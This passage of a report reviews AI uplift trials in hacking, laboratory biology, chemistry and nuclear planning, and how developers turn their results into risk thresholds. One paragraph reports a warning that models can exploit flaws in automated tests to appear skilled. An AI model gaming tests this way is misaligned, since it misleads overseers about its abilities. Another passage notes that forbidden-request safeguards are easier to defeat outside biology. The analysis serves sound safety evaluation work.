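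Laboratory work can be easy to measure. In the Active Site trial run by Hong and colleagues, an automated counter measured how many cells were alive, and participants who sent off the DNA they had made received its sequence within 24 hours. Both methods gave clear results, but making something to measure could take days or weeks.

Quick results also did not ensure that people corrected their mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 31 of the 77 people with AI used an unworkable design in their last attempt at the DNA task. Some may have run out of time to try another design, but many probably never realised that theirs was wrong. That fits Hong and colleagues' suggestion that novices may not recognise wrong answers, although the trial did not measure this ability.

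A novice also has trouble telling whether a failure came from bad advice or bad technique. Suppose a piece of advice has a 50% chance of being right and wrong advice never works. The table shows how much someone could learn about the advice from one failure, depending on how reliably they can carry it out. The success rates are invented.

| Who carries out the advice | How often right advice works | Chance the advice was right, after one failure |
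|---|---|---|
| A computer running a command | 99% | 1% |
| A skilled scientist | 90% | 9% |
| A novice in a laboratory | 20% | 44% |

After one failure, the scientist can be fairly sure that the advice was wrong, while the novice has learned almost nothing. The novice would need ten or eleven failures in a row to be equally sure, which at four working days per attempt would take about as long as the whole Active Site trial. Real failures often give more information than this, but a novice may not be able to interpret it.

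In hacking, the computer carries out each command exactly, so even a novice's failures are some evidence about the quality of the advice. In a laboratory, a failure could come from either the instructions or the novice's technique, and getting results faster wouldn't show which. This difference probably matters more than the wait for laboratory results.

People can correct some mistakes without any outside check. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best answer at regular intervals. On most of the question sets, scores rose over time for people with AI and hardly changed for people without it. Since nobody told them whether they were right, the AI group must have improved by asking more questions, reading further or comparing models. About half of them expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Agreement between models would have been only weak evidence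 that an answer was right, because models trained on similar material can make the same mistakes.

Participants may not have known which kind of help mattered. Only 12% rated error detection as the most useful thing AI did for them, but the researchers estimated that AI raised the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error by 37 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 67). That interval is wide, and the estimate is also rough because an AI model classified the responses.

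### Whether people can tell that AI helped

People can correctly judge that an attempt worked and still be badly wrong about whether AI helped. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary programming. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI.

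| Source of the estimate | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI than without it, but believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% reduction they believed in.

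The developers could check their work quite easily by running the code, and another developer usually reviewed it before it became part of the project. But they did each task only once, so they could not see how long it would have taken without AI. Users in every field have this problem, even when they can check success quickly. Researchers therefore can't replace a control group by asking hackers or biologists how much AI helped them.

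The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, including 10 from the original study. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably sped the developers up by then, and by more than these estimates.

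METR thinks so because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

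In uplift studies generally, a fair comparison group becomes harder to find as people rely more on AI, so the effect of AI may become harder to measure as it grows. Random assignment doesn't help if the people or tasks that would gain most never enter the study. Trials with fixed tasks avoid part of the problem, because participants can't hold back the tasks they would rather do with AI.

Surveys don't need a comparison group, but they again have the problem that people are judging their own work. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

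METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR notes that surveys tend to report larger gains than experiments, although the surveys are mostly more recent, so better AI could explain some of the difference.

People can also be too pessimistic about AI's usefulness. The AI group in Active Site's study lost faith in AI despite doing slightly better than the control group on most tasks. Outside a study, such misjudgments could affect what novices achieve with AI, because they may give up on it when it is useful or persist with a hopeless plan when they wrongly think AI is working.

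### How AI can benefit from clear results

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a case in which an AI model received clear laboratory results. Working with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, OpenAI asked GPT-5 to improve a harmless, routine procedure for copying DNA. The model proposed changes, and human scientists carried them out and reported how many copies they obtained. Each cycle took one or two days. The final procedure produced 79 times as many verified copies as the original from the same amount of DNA.

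For one of the procedure's two stages, OpenAI had the model propose 8 to 10 changes in each of five rounds and gave it the best results before each new round. The best change improved efficiency 2.6-fold. For the other stage, the model proposed 13 changes in a single round, without feedback, and the best gave a 36-fold improvement.

Most of the gain therefore came from the stage without a feedback loop. The scientists still needed the clear measure to identify the best of the 13 proposals. But the experiment is better evidence that AI can produce good ideas for skilled people to test than that it learns quickly from laboratory results. One stage may also have had more room for improvement than the other. Nobody tested how well human scientists would have done with the same number of proposals, so the result does not measure uplift.

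The experiment also shows how an objective measurement can mislead. The scientists first measured each change only once. When they repeated the eight most promising changes from the five-round stage, many of the gains shrank, as one would expect after picking the best of many noisy results. Even if none of the 44 changes tested in that stage had made any difference, the best one would have looked about 2.2 standard deviations better than average by luck. OpenAI caught the false leads because it had skilled staff who could repeat the work, and it confirmed the final result in three separate experiments.

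Clear results also help developers train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, software marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This method suits mathematics, programming and capture-the-flag challenges because software can mark attempts at almost no cost.

Developers can check far more hacking attempts than laboratory experiments. A developer running 1,000 practice systems, with one attempt per hour on each, would get 24,000 graded attempts a day. OpenAI's laboratory produced 8 to 10 results per cycle. OpenAI observes that AI's scientific progress has been most visible in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, where people can check ideas rigorously without physical experiments. That fits the idea that easy checking speeds up progress, though these fields also differ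 from biology in other ways, such as how much of the work people can do in writing.

This is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster at hacking than at guiding laboratory work. The rapid progress on RAND's challenges is therefore a poor guide to how soon novices will succeed at a long laboratory project.

AI can still improve at biology even though checking is slow. Models already outscore many experts on written biology questions, and developers can train models on questions with known answers. Software can also mark some computer-based biology tasks. Skills that a model gains from mathematics and programming, such as noticing its own errors, may carry over to biology. How much they carry over is uncertain, but it could affect AI's progress in biology more than the shortage of laboratory results does.

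Automatic marking has its own weakness, because training rewards whatever the software accepts. AISI warns that a model may appear to have a skill after completing a difficult task when it has instead exploited a flaw in the test. The value of a fast, clear check therefore depends on how well passing it reflects what the researchers want to know.

### The step that nobody tests

A practice server can run the same software as a real one, so breaking into it is a small example of the real act. To test whether a result holds on a defended network, researchers can add defenders, and companies can pay testers to attack their actual systems. Real break-ins are also common enough to check predictions against, although investigators often can't tell whether the attacker used AI.

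Responsible biology tests have to stop much earlier. Hong and colleagues note that some of Active Site's harmless stand-in tasks, particularly the DNA task, were simpler than the equivalent real work. Nobody can ethically test whether a person who completes such tasks could go on to make a weapon, so that inference always rests on judgement. More participants and better instruments would make the results on the stand-in tasks more precise, but they would not make that judgement more reliable.

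Suppose that 20% of novices complete a stand-in without AI and 30% complete it with AI, and that 1% of those who complete it without AI could also manage everything else that the real act requires. The trial has measured a ratio of 1.5, but the ratio for the whole act depends on how AI affects the untested part:

| Invented effect of AI on the untested part | Whole act without AI | Whole act with AI | Ratio |
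|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5 |
| Doubles the chance of success | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.0 |
| Halves the chance of success | 0.2% | 0.15% | 0.75 |

The trial's results would be identical in all three cases. AI might halve the chance of success if it helped people complete the stand-in without learning skills they would need later. It might double the chance if the later work were mostly planning and analysis. Experts can argue about which is more likely, but they can't use the experiment that would normally settle it.

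The same limit applies to some cyberattacks. Researchers can't shut down a working power grid to test an attack, so AISI uses a simulated industrial control system. They can, however, test harmless biology from start to finish, as OpenAI did. A test can include the real act only if researchers can contain or undo the damage. For an ordinary company network they usually can, by attacking a copy or getting the owner's permission. Claims about novices sabotaging a power station, like claims about pathogens, have to rest partly on judgement, although a simulation that runs the real control software can reduce the guesswork.

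## Which cyber findings hold in biology, chemistry and nuclear risk

Most of what the cyber trials found about chatbots also roughly holds in biology. Chatbots helped people get started and saved some time, but did not get novices through the hardest tasks. Cyber research later found that an agent can make its user's skill almost irrelevant, but no public study has tested this in a laboratory. There is much less evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and almost all of it comes from tests of models and from written plans.

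### When a result carries over

In their textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell ask whether an effect would hold for other people, other versions of the treatment, other outcomes and other settings. Going from a hacking trial with chatbots to laboratory work with AI agents would change all four.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim later gave the problem a mathematical form, which they call transportability. In the simplest case, researchers identify the factors that change the size of an effect and measure the effect separately at each level of those factors. They then reweight the results to match the new setting:

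effect in the new setting = sum, over all levels, of (effect at that level in the trial × share of the new setting at that level)

Aguirre and colleagues estimated that AI added 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants on RAND's easiest attack chain. If the gain depended only on skill, the expected gain for a new group of 90% novices and 10% technical participants would be 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 5, or 16.7 points.

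Reweighting a trial's results to fit a new setting works only if researchers know every factor that matters, have measured them all in both settings, and have trial results for every level of each factor found in the new setting. Going from hacking to laboratory work clearly fails the last condition. The amount of hands-on work must affect how much a chatbot can help, but nobody in RAND's trial did any, so there is no result to reweight.

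Safeguards also vary by field. AISI tested how much effort it took to make models answer forbidden requests, and often found it much easier outside biological misuse, one of the best-defended categories. The uplift from a model with its safeguards on therefore depends partly on how hard its developer has worked to protect that field.

Strictly, the formula doesn't apply, because capturing a flag and growing cells are different outcomes. Nobody can convert RAND's 18 points into a forecast for biology. Any prediction therefore depends on a judgement about why AI helped. If AI helped people hack for a reason that also applies in a laboratory, it will probably help there too, though by an unknown amount. But two fields can show the same pattern for different reasons, and then a change in one is weak evidence about the other.

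| Finding from the cyber studies | Written biology | Laboratory biology |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps most with early steps | No clear evidence | Partly matched |
| 2025 chatbots don't get novices through hard tasks from start to finish | Matched for complete attack plans | Matched |
| Novices gain more than skilled people | One study points the other way | Untested |
| Work goes faster | Little evidence | Matched on one task |
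| Agents make the user's skill almost irrelevant | Partly matched | Untested |

### Where chatbots helped

RAND's finding about early steps reasonably matches the Active Site trial, where Hong and colleagues found that people with AI asked for their first materials sooner. The likely cause is that beginners often don't know where to start, which is true in both fields.

The Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues fits less well. On the first attempt, all five people with AI and four of the five without it passed the first day's work. The groups differed more on the second day, when three of five passed with AI and one of four passed without it. Everyone who reached the third day finished.

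The pilot's groups of five are too small to prove much, but they illustrate why early steps can't always gain the most from AI. AI can raise the success rate only at a step where some people would otherwise fail. Many novices may have got stuck on RAND's opening questions, while at Los Alamos almost everyone managed the first day. Where beginners get stuck, and whether an explanation would help them continue, is probably a better guide to where a chatbot will help with a new task than the order of the steps.

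Results in hacking and biology are most similar on the hardest tasks. Hardly anyone finished RAND's harder attack chains or Active Site's full laboratory sequence, with or without a 2025 chatbot. But this similarity is a poor basis for prediction, because people may have failed for different reasons. In hacking, Sperisen and colleagues showed that newer models working as agents could solve every challenge. In the laboratory, newer models might prevent some of the unworkable designs that Rodriguez and colleagues found in participants' notebooks, but a person would still have to do the experiment.

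The evidence that AI saves time is stronger for laboratory work than for hacking, because the cell culture estimate included people who never succeeded and RAND's speed figures did not. Active Site also reports that people with AI needed fewer attempts.

AI probably saves time in different ways in hacking and biology. A hacker with an agent can fail quickly and try again, so a fast agent can be useful even if it is wrong quite often. Laboratory work often involves waiting for cells to grow. If half of a task is waiting, AI that doubles the speed of everything else cuts the total time by only a quarter. Avoiding a failed attempt saves the waiting time as well, so good advice at the start may be worth more in a laboratory than quick advice.

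### What an agent can take over

On RAND's challenges, the agent could run every step itself because every step was a computer command. Models can also do some written biology tasks on their own. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents have beaten the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory-automation tasks.

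Agents are less reliable when they have to plan a whole experiment. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested models on planning molecular cloning, a routine way of combining and copying DNA. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. With ten attempts at each task, it left 14 of 50 unsolved. If all the tasks had been equally hard and each attempt independent, it would have left only about two unsolved. So some tasks must have been much harder for the model than others, and more attempts would help little with those.

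The model solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once, which would be an impressive result in a hacking competition, but in biology someone has to work out which of the ten plans for each task is right. *BenchBench-Cloning* reports that the plans failed because of errors an experienced molecular biologist would routinely check for, and rarely because the model lacked basic knowledge. A novice probably wouldn't know to check for those errors, so the novice and the agent could easily miss the same mistake.

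Even with a perfect plan, a novice would need materials, a suitable place to work, and the ability to handle everything correctly. The public laboratory trials supplied the first two, so they could not measure how often people would fail to get them. Suppose 10% of novices could get the materials and a laboratory, half of those would have a workable plan, and 40% of those with a workable plan could carry it out. Then 2% would succeed (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4). An agent that always produced a workable plan would raise this to 4%, and further improvements in planning could not raise it higher.

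RAND's hacking challenges had almost no limits of this kind, because anyone who could install the agent had all the materials they needed. A real attack on a defended network faces more of these limits, such as the need to avoid being noticed, but an agent can work on many of them too.

Robots could do some of the handling. In a test described in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled pieces of DNA correctly in all three experiments. Most of the model's errors were coding mistakes, which it fixed in one round once the researchers showed it the error message.

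This part of laboratory work has the quick feedback that makes hacking easy to delegate, because software rejects a faulty script before anyone has used any material. The model did better with the real robot than in simulation. The researchers suspect this was because the model didn't always check its work thoroughly in simulation, whereas with the robot the researchers kept trying the script until no errors remained. The people who kept trying it already had the relevant skills. Three successes in three attempts are also compatible with a true success rate below 40%.

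Developers have begun to test longer workflows. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2, in which Sequitur Research examined how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, using harmless organisms. A simulation can show whether an agent plans sensibly and issues valid commands. It is much worse at showing what happens when a sample is contaminated or a machine jams, unless its designers included those problems.

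The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also says it is hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still holds back people trying to make biological or chemical weapons. It notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons.

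### Skill or knowledge

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that an untrained person in biology usually lacks skill rather than knowledge. They distinguish "real uplift", which makes someone competent at a task in practice, from uplift that only improves what a person knows or can write down. On this view, cyber findings should carry over poorly to biology. A chatbot can give a hacker the exact command to type, and typing it takes no skill, but a beginner can follow correct laboratory instructions and still fail.

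Jia and colleagues dispute how long a lack of skill holds novices back, and they also question how much of that skill matters. Other researchers have divided tacit knowledge into muscle memory, expert judgement that nobody has written down, and know-how spread across a team. These categories explain why knowledge is hard to put into words, but not whether a person needs it to do harm.

They also mention the 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. But those students usually have supervisors and teammates, and Jia and colleagues themselves list help from a team as one kind of know-how.

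The two positions predict different results for a new trial. People using 2026 models should do little better than people using 2025 models if hands-on skill is the main barrier, but clearly better, as in hacking, if bad advice was the main barrier. The notebooks from the Active Site trial support the second prediction for the DNA task, where unworkable designs caused most of the failures. They provide no evidence about cell culture, where the work is mostly practical but AI seems to have helped most. This may be because much of what looks like manual skill is knowing what to watch for, which a chatbot can explain.

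The line between skill and knowledge doesn't separate what AI can help with from what it can't. Judging laboratory problems by eye, such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading, is often called a skill, but AISI found that by mid-2025 models could outperform experts on questions based on images of such problems. To get this help, a novice would still have to think of photographing the problem.

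### Novices or experts

Less skilled people seemed to gain more from AI in the cyber trials, but experts gained more in OpenAI's 2024 study of written biology tasks, where the experts had a less restricted model. The evidence is weak in both fields, and no public laboratory trial appears to have compared experts with less skilled people.

The fields may differ because a beginner at hacking can try a chatbot's advice and see if it works, which is harder to do in biology. Biology experts can ask better questions and reject bad answers, so they may get more than novices from the same model, at least on tasks they couldn't already do well. On easier tasks, novices still have more room to improve.

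People also disagree about whether novices or experts matter more for safety. Those who worry most about experts point to past attackers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, included trained scientists, and the FBI concluded that a US government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Experts are also likely to make use of a new model sooner, so by the time a trial shows that novices can do something dangerous, experts may have been able to for a while.

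The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose there are 1,000 novice would-be attackers for every expert, and that AI raises each expert's chance of success by 5 percentage points. If it raises each novice's chance by 0.01 points, novices account for twice as much added danger as experts, but if it raises it by only 0.001 points, experts account for five times as much as novices. No feasible trial could distinguish 0.01 from 0.001 points, so counting people can't settle which group adds more danger.

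*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for leaving experts out of a large study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) planning. One is that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect of AI. That would happen if researchers compared experts with AI to novices without it. But if they randomly assign experts to work with or without AI, both groups have the same existing ability on average, so it doesn't inflate the measured effect.

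Their better reason is that most developers' safety policies focus on whether a model would enable people who could not otherwise pose a serious threat, and experts are not the obvious example. But the line between experts and such people is blurry. A trained biologist who lacks one important technique can't carry out the whole task either, and AI may need to supply much less to that person than to a beginner.

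Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, wrote in an essay for METR that researchers should start piloting expert trials now. These will be harder to run than novice trials because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and, if the task is to invent something new, there may be no established result to measure them against. The research also needs closer oversight, because a capable team might succeed at something dangerous.

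Any head start that experts had over novices on RAND's hacking challenges did not last long once AI agents could solve them. An expert's head start could last much longer in laboratory work, where an expert still contributes good technique and access to a laboratory. If it does, trials that include only novices would give a later warning in biology than they did in hacking.

### Evidence on chemistry

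Most public evidence on chemistry comes from tests of models without human participants. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for chemistry and biology. Experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology questions. By late 2025, the best models scored about 60% higher than the experts on the biology questions, and their performance in chemistry was quickly catching up.

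*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's November account of a new model, includes a study with human participants for biology. For chemistry, it relies on WMDP-Chem, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The models tested scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The report acknowledges that a higher score does not by itself show that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

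The developer judged that Beam adds an immaterial amount to biological-weapons capability compared with open-weight models, which anyone can already download. That comparison may be a reasonable basis for deciding whether to release one more model, but it doesn't show how much the open-weight models have already added to that capability.

Two studies have tested chemical planning with people. Meta found no significant uplift in its test of Llama 3 but published too little detail for the result to be assessed. Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, published much more. Their chemical results show that good advice may not produce uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of cases, the highest figure of the four fields, but the plans people wrote with the model were not scientifically better by a margin that met the study's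 criteria.

Those two results are compatible, because a search engine may already lead people to equally good explanations, or people may fail to use expert advice in the few hours they have. Either way, testing the model alone would have been misleading about how much it helped people. The study did find that the non-scientific parts of chemical plans improved somewhat when people revised earlier drafts.

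No public trial appears to have tested whether AI helps novices with practical chemistry. Such a trial could use harmless stand-in tasks, as in biology. Without a trial, it is unknown whether chemistry resembles cell culture, where AI probably helped, or Active Site's DNA task, where it didn't.

### Evidence on radiological and nuclear risk

Gupta and colleagues ran the only large public study to use one design across all four fields. Its 527 participants were non-experts. For chemistry, biology and radiology, they needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The nuclear part required no courses and excluded anyone who had taken more than two in nuclear science.

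In each field, one group spent six hours writing a fictional attack plan with a search engine. A second group did the same with a pre-release AI model. A third group used the search engine on the first day, then returned for four hours on another day to revise their plans with the model. Four to six scientific and security experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used AI.

The researchers counted an uplift as "material" if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. They also compared the experts' estimates of how likely the plans were to work with how often real plots had gone that far in the past:

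| Field | Expert-level instruction from the model | Experts' estimate that plans would succeed in delivery | Threshold from past cases | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The radiological result is the most worrying, but the thresholds exaggerate its contrast with the chemical and nuclear results. The radiological threshold is only 7% because 3 of 42 known plots led to an attempt to use a weapon, while the chemical threshold is higher because 214 of 387 did. The chemical and nuclear plans would also have passed a 7% threshold. Oddly, a field counts as dangerous more easily when fewer of its past plots led to an attempt. The finding of material uplift is better evidence because it does not depend on these thresholds.

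The results for revised plans have a different weakness. Everyone who revised a plan had the model on the second day, so some of the improvement may have come from four more hours of work. Gupta and colleagues could have fixed this by bringing back some of the people without AI for a second day. Meta's hacking test had the same flaw.

The comparison of new plans is fairer. The radiological effect also seems clearest there, since the researchers describe significant gains in the scientific quality of new radiological plans. In most of the fields, about 45 people wrote new plans with the model and 90 without it. A study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation on a single measure. Because the researchers corrected for testing many measures, the difference would have had to be larger for the same chance of detection. They could therefore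 have missed moderate uplift in the other three fields.

Amazon added safeguards for radiological topics before releasing the model more widely, and in a second test the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) also reports uplift in radiological planning and results below the threshold in the other three fields. Both documents come from Amazon and may describe some of the same research, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings.

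The nuclear result covers only planning how to obtain and move nuclear material illegally. The researchers chose this task because they consider it the main danger from people without state support. Participants did not plan how to design or build a weapon, so the study did not test whether AI helps with the physics or engineering.

Physical limits are also strongest for nuclear weapons. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that governments can control nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs. Biological threats start from things that exist in nature and multiply, and people can work on them with common laboratory equipment. An AI agent that made nuclear planning easy would leave the main obstacle, getting fissile material, whereas one that made biological planning easy might remove a larger share of the difficulty. The claim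 that agents put an attack within reach of novices is the cyber finding least likely to hold for nuclear weapons.

Beyond Amazon's work, there is very little evidence on radiological or nuclear risk. The test areas AISI lists in its public trends report include chemistry and biology but not these two fields. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, covering a mixture of all four fields, which found no significant uplift. Elsewhere they say that Anthropic's assessments had no control groups, so it is unclear how reliable that result is. No public study appears to have tested novices on hands-on radiological or nuclear work, even with harmless stand-ins.

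### Whether one trial can stand for others

Few trials exist, so it matters whether a result in one field is informative about others. The Active Site trial directly tested only whether AI helps novices with certain laboratory tasks, but Righetti considers it useful for thinking about many other threats, especially because models' benchmark scores appear highly correlated across fields.

Gupta and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that developers must test each field separately. Their study is good evidence for this, because ratings of the model's instruction ranged from 19% to 69% across fields although the design was much the same. It is weaker evidence that uplift itself differs, because the method compares each field with its own control group rather than with the other fields.

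Both can be right, because a correlation shows that scores rise together, not that they are equal. Suppose three successive models score 60%, 70% and 80% in chemistry and 20%, 30% and 40% in biology. The scores are perfectly correlated, but anyone who assumed a model did as well in biology as in chemistry would overestimate its biology score by 40 percentage points. Benchmarks also leave out the user and the physical work, which are most likely to differ between hacking, laboratory work and nuclear smuggling.

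A result in one field is therefore more useful as a warning that other fields may have changed than as an estimate of how much. When agents suddenly solved RAND's challenges, that was a good reason to repeat the written biology and chemistry studies with agents, because whatever made the models better at hacking had probably made them better at other computer work. It was a much weaker reason to expect novices to succeed in a laboratory, and it was no basis for estimating how many would.

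## From trial results to risk estimates and release decisions

The damage from hacking depends not only on how often attacks succeed but also on how many people attack, how often they try and how much harm each successful attack does. So if AI makes novices one and a half times as likely to break into a practice system, hacking won't necessarily do one and a half times as much damage. Anyone who uses a trial to decide what safeguards a model needs has to find or guess those other numbers. Rough data exist for most of them in cyber, but in biology nearly all would be guesses.

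### From success rates to harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated yearly harm by multiplying four inputs. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
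| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Damage per year | $10 million | $60 million | 6 |

A trial that measured success per attempt would correctly report a ratio of 1.5, although the damage had risen sixfold. Murray and colleagues call a higher chance of success "efficacy uplift", a larger number of attacks "volume uplift", and the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims "target uplift". Trials mostly measure efficacy uplift. The inputs also affect each other, since a type of attack that succeeds more often may attract more attackers.

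The project, led by the non-profit SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, the researchers used past incidents to estimate the harm without AI. They then asked how each input to that estimate would change if attackers had AI that could complete particular tasks on two hacking benchmarks. With the AI of autumn 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine cases. No single input drove the increase in every case, and AI did not consistently help less skilled attackers more than skilled ones.

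These results are only as reliable as the estimates they use, and most of the estimates of AI's effect came from an AI model. Nine human experts, out of 43 invited, estimated the effect in one case, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight cases, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five invented experts. In the case that both covered, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in harm was also much larger than the model's, in places more than ten times as large.

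Estimated harm fell in two of the nine cases. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, whose ranges were narrower than those in the original data, which lowered the averages. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right.

The human experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Trials measure success rates, which are probabilities, so even an excellent trial would not resolve the experts' largest disagreements.

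### The inputs that biology lacks

| Input | Evidence in cyber | Evidence in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Police, government and security-company reports, with large gaps | A short list of known plots |
| Attempts per attacker | Partial records of attacks that somebody detected | Almost none |
| Chance of success without AI | Past incidents and practice attacks | Trials of some harmless stand-in steps, and judgement for the rest |
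| AI's effect on that chance | Trials, tests of agents and expert estimates | Trials of written work and stand-in tasks |
| Damage per success | Ransoms and recovery costs, which vary widely from year to year | A few past attacks, natural outbreaks and simulations |

Even the cyber data are poor. Attackers publicise only some of their successes, victims often keep quiet, and sources give very different values for the same statistic. But attacks are common enough for someone to notice when an estimate is badly wrong.

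In biology, uncertainty about the other inputs can far outweigh what a trial finds about AI's effect. Suppose informed guesses range from 1 to 100 people trying each year, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 for each person's chance of success, and from 1,000 to 1 million deaths per success. The expected number of deaths then ranges from 0.01 to 100,000 a year, a ten-million-fold range. Active Site's pooled estimate of AI's effect on a typical laboratory task ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, or 3.5-fold. Halving that range with a larger trial would hardly reduce the uncertainty about expected deaths.

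A trial is more useful for estimating how much AI changes the risk. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely and changed nothing else, the risk would be 1.4 times as high, whatever it was before. This calculation fails when almost nobody makes the attempt today. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. Without AI there are no such attackers, so no ratio can be calculated. Novices trying to make biological weapons are close to that case.

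### How companies word their thresholds

AI developers describe levels of capability in words and say what safeguards a model needs at each level. They mostly avoid estimating harm in numbers. The table compares the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The wording of OpenAI's "High" thresholds appears in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

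| Company | Biological and chemical threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, potentially catastrophic weapons | None |
| OpenAI, "High" | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
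| Google DeepMind | Gives people with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic has a second threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

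OpenAI's biological threshold depends on what a novice can do with AI compared with a novice without it, so a controlled trial is close to a direct test. Its cyber threshold depends on what the AI can automate and doesn't mention novices or a comparison group. RAND's re-test with agents is the right kind of evidence for that threshold, though its practice systems were deliberately vulnerable rather than reasonably well defended. RAND's trial of chatbots is a much better study of people but provides less evidence about the cyber threshold.

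Comparing new models with the tools of 2021 avoids the risk of measuring only what each model adds to the last and missing how those additions accumulate. But this comparison is hard to do, because a control group today has videos, websites and search results that did not exist in 2021.

Anthropic and OpenAI each use a single threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so evidence from a biology trial may determine the safeguards for chemistry. This applies results from one field to another, as using cyber results in biology does. The Amazon study that tested both fields found large differences in how well the model taught them.

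### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards although it had not established that the model was dangerous. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from 14 May 2025 allowed two routes to release. The company could show that a model was far enough below the thresholds to be released under its ordinary safeguards, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Otherwise it had to apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model didn't need anything stronger. A model near a threshold therefore needed ASL-3 safeguards even if nobody had shown that it had crossed the threshold.

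In the trial of written plans, Opus 4 multiplied novices' scores by 2.53. Anthropic's threat models suggested that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. The estimate was just below the lower limit and came from a very small trial, so Anthropic concluded that it could not rule the risk out.

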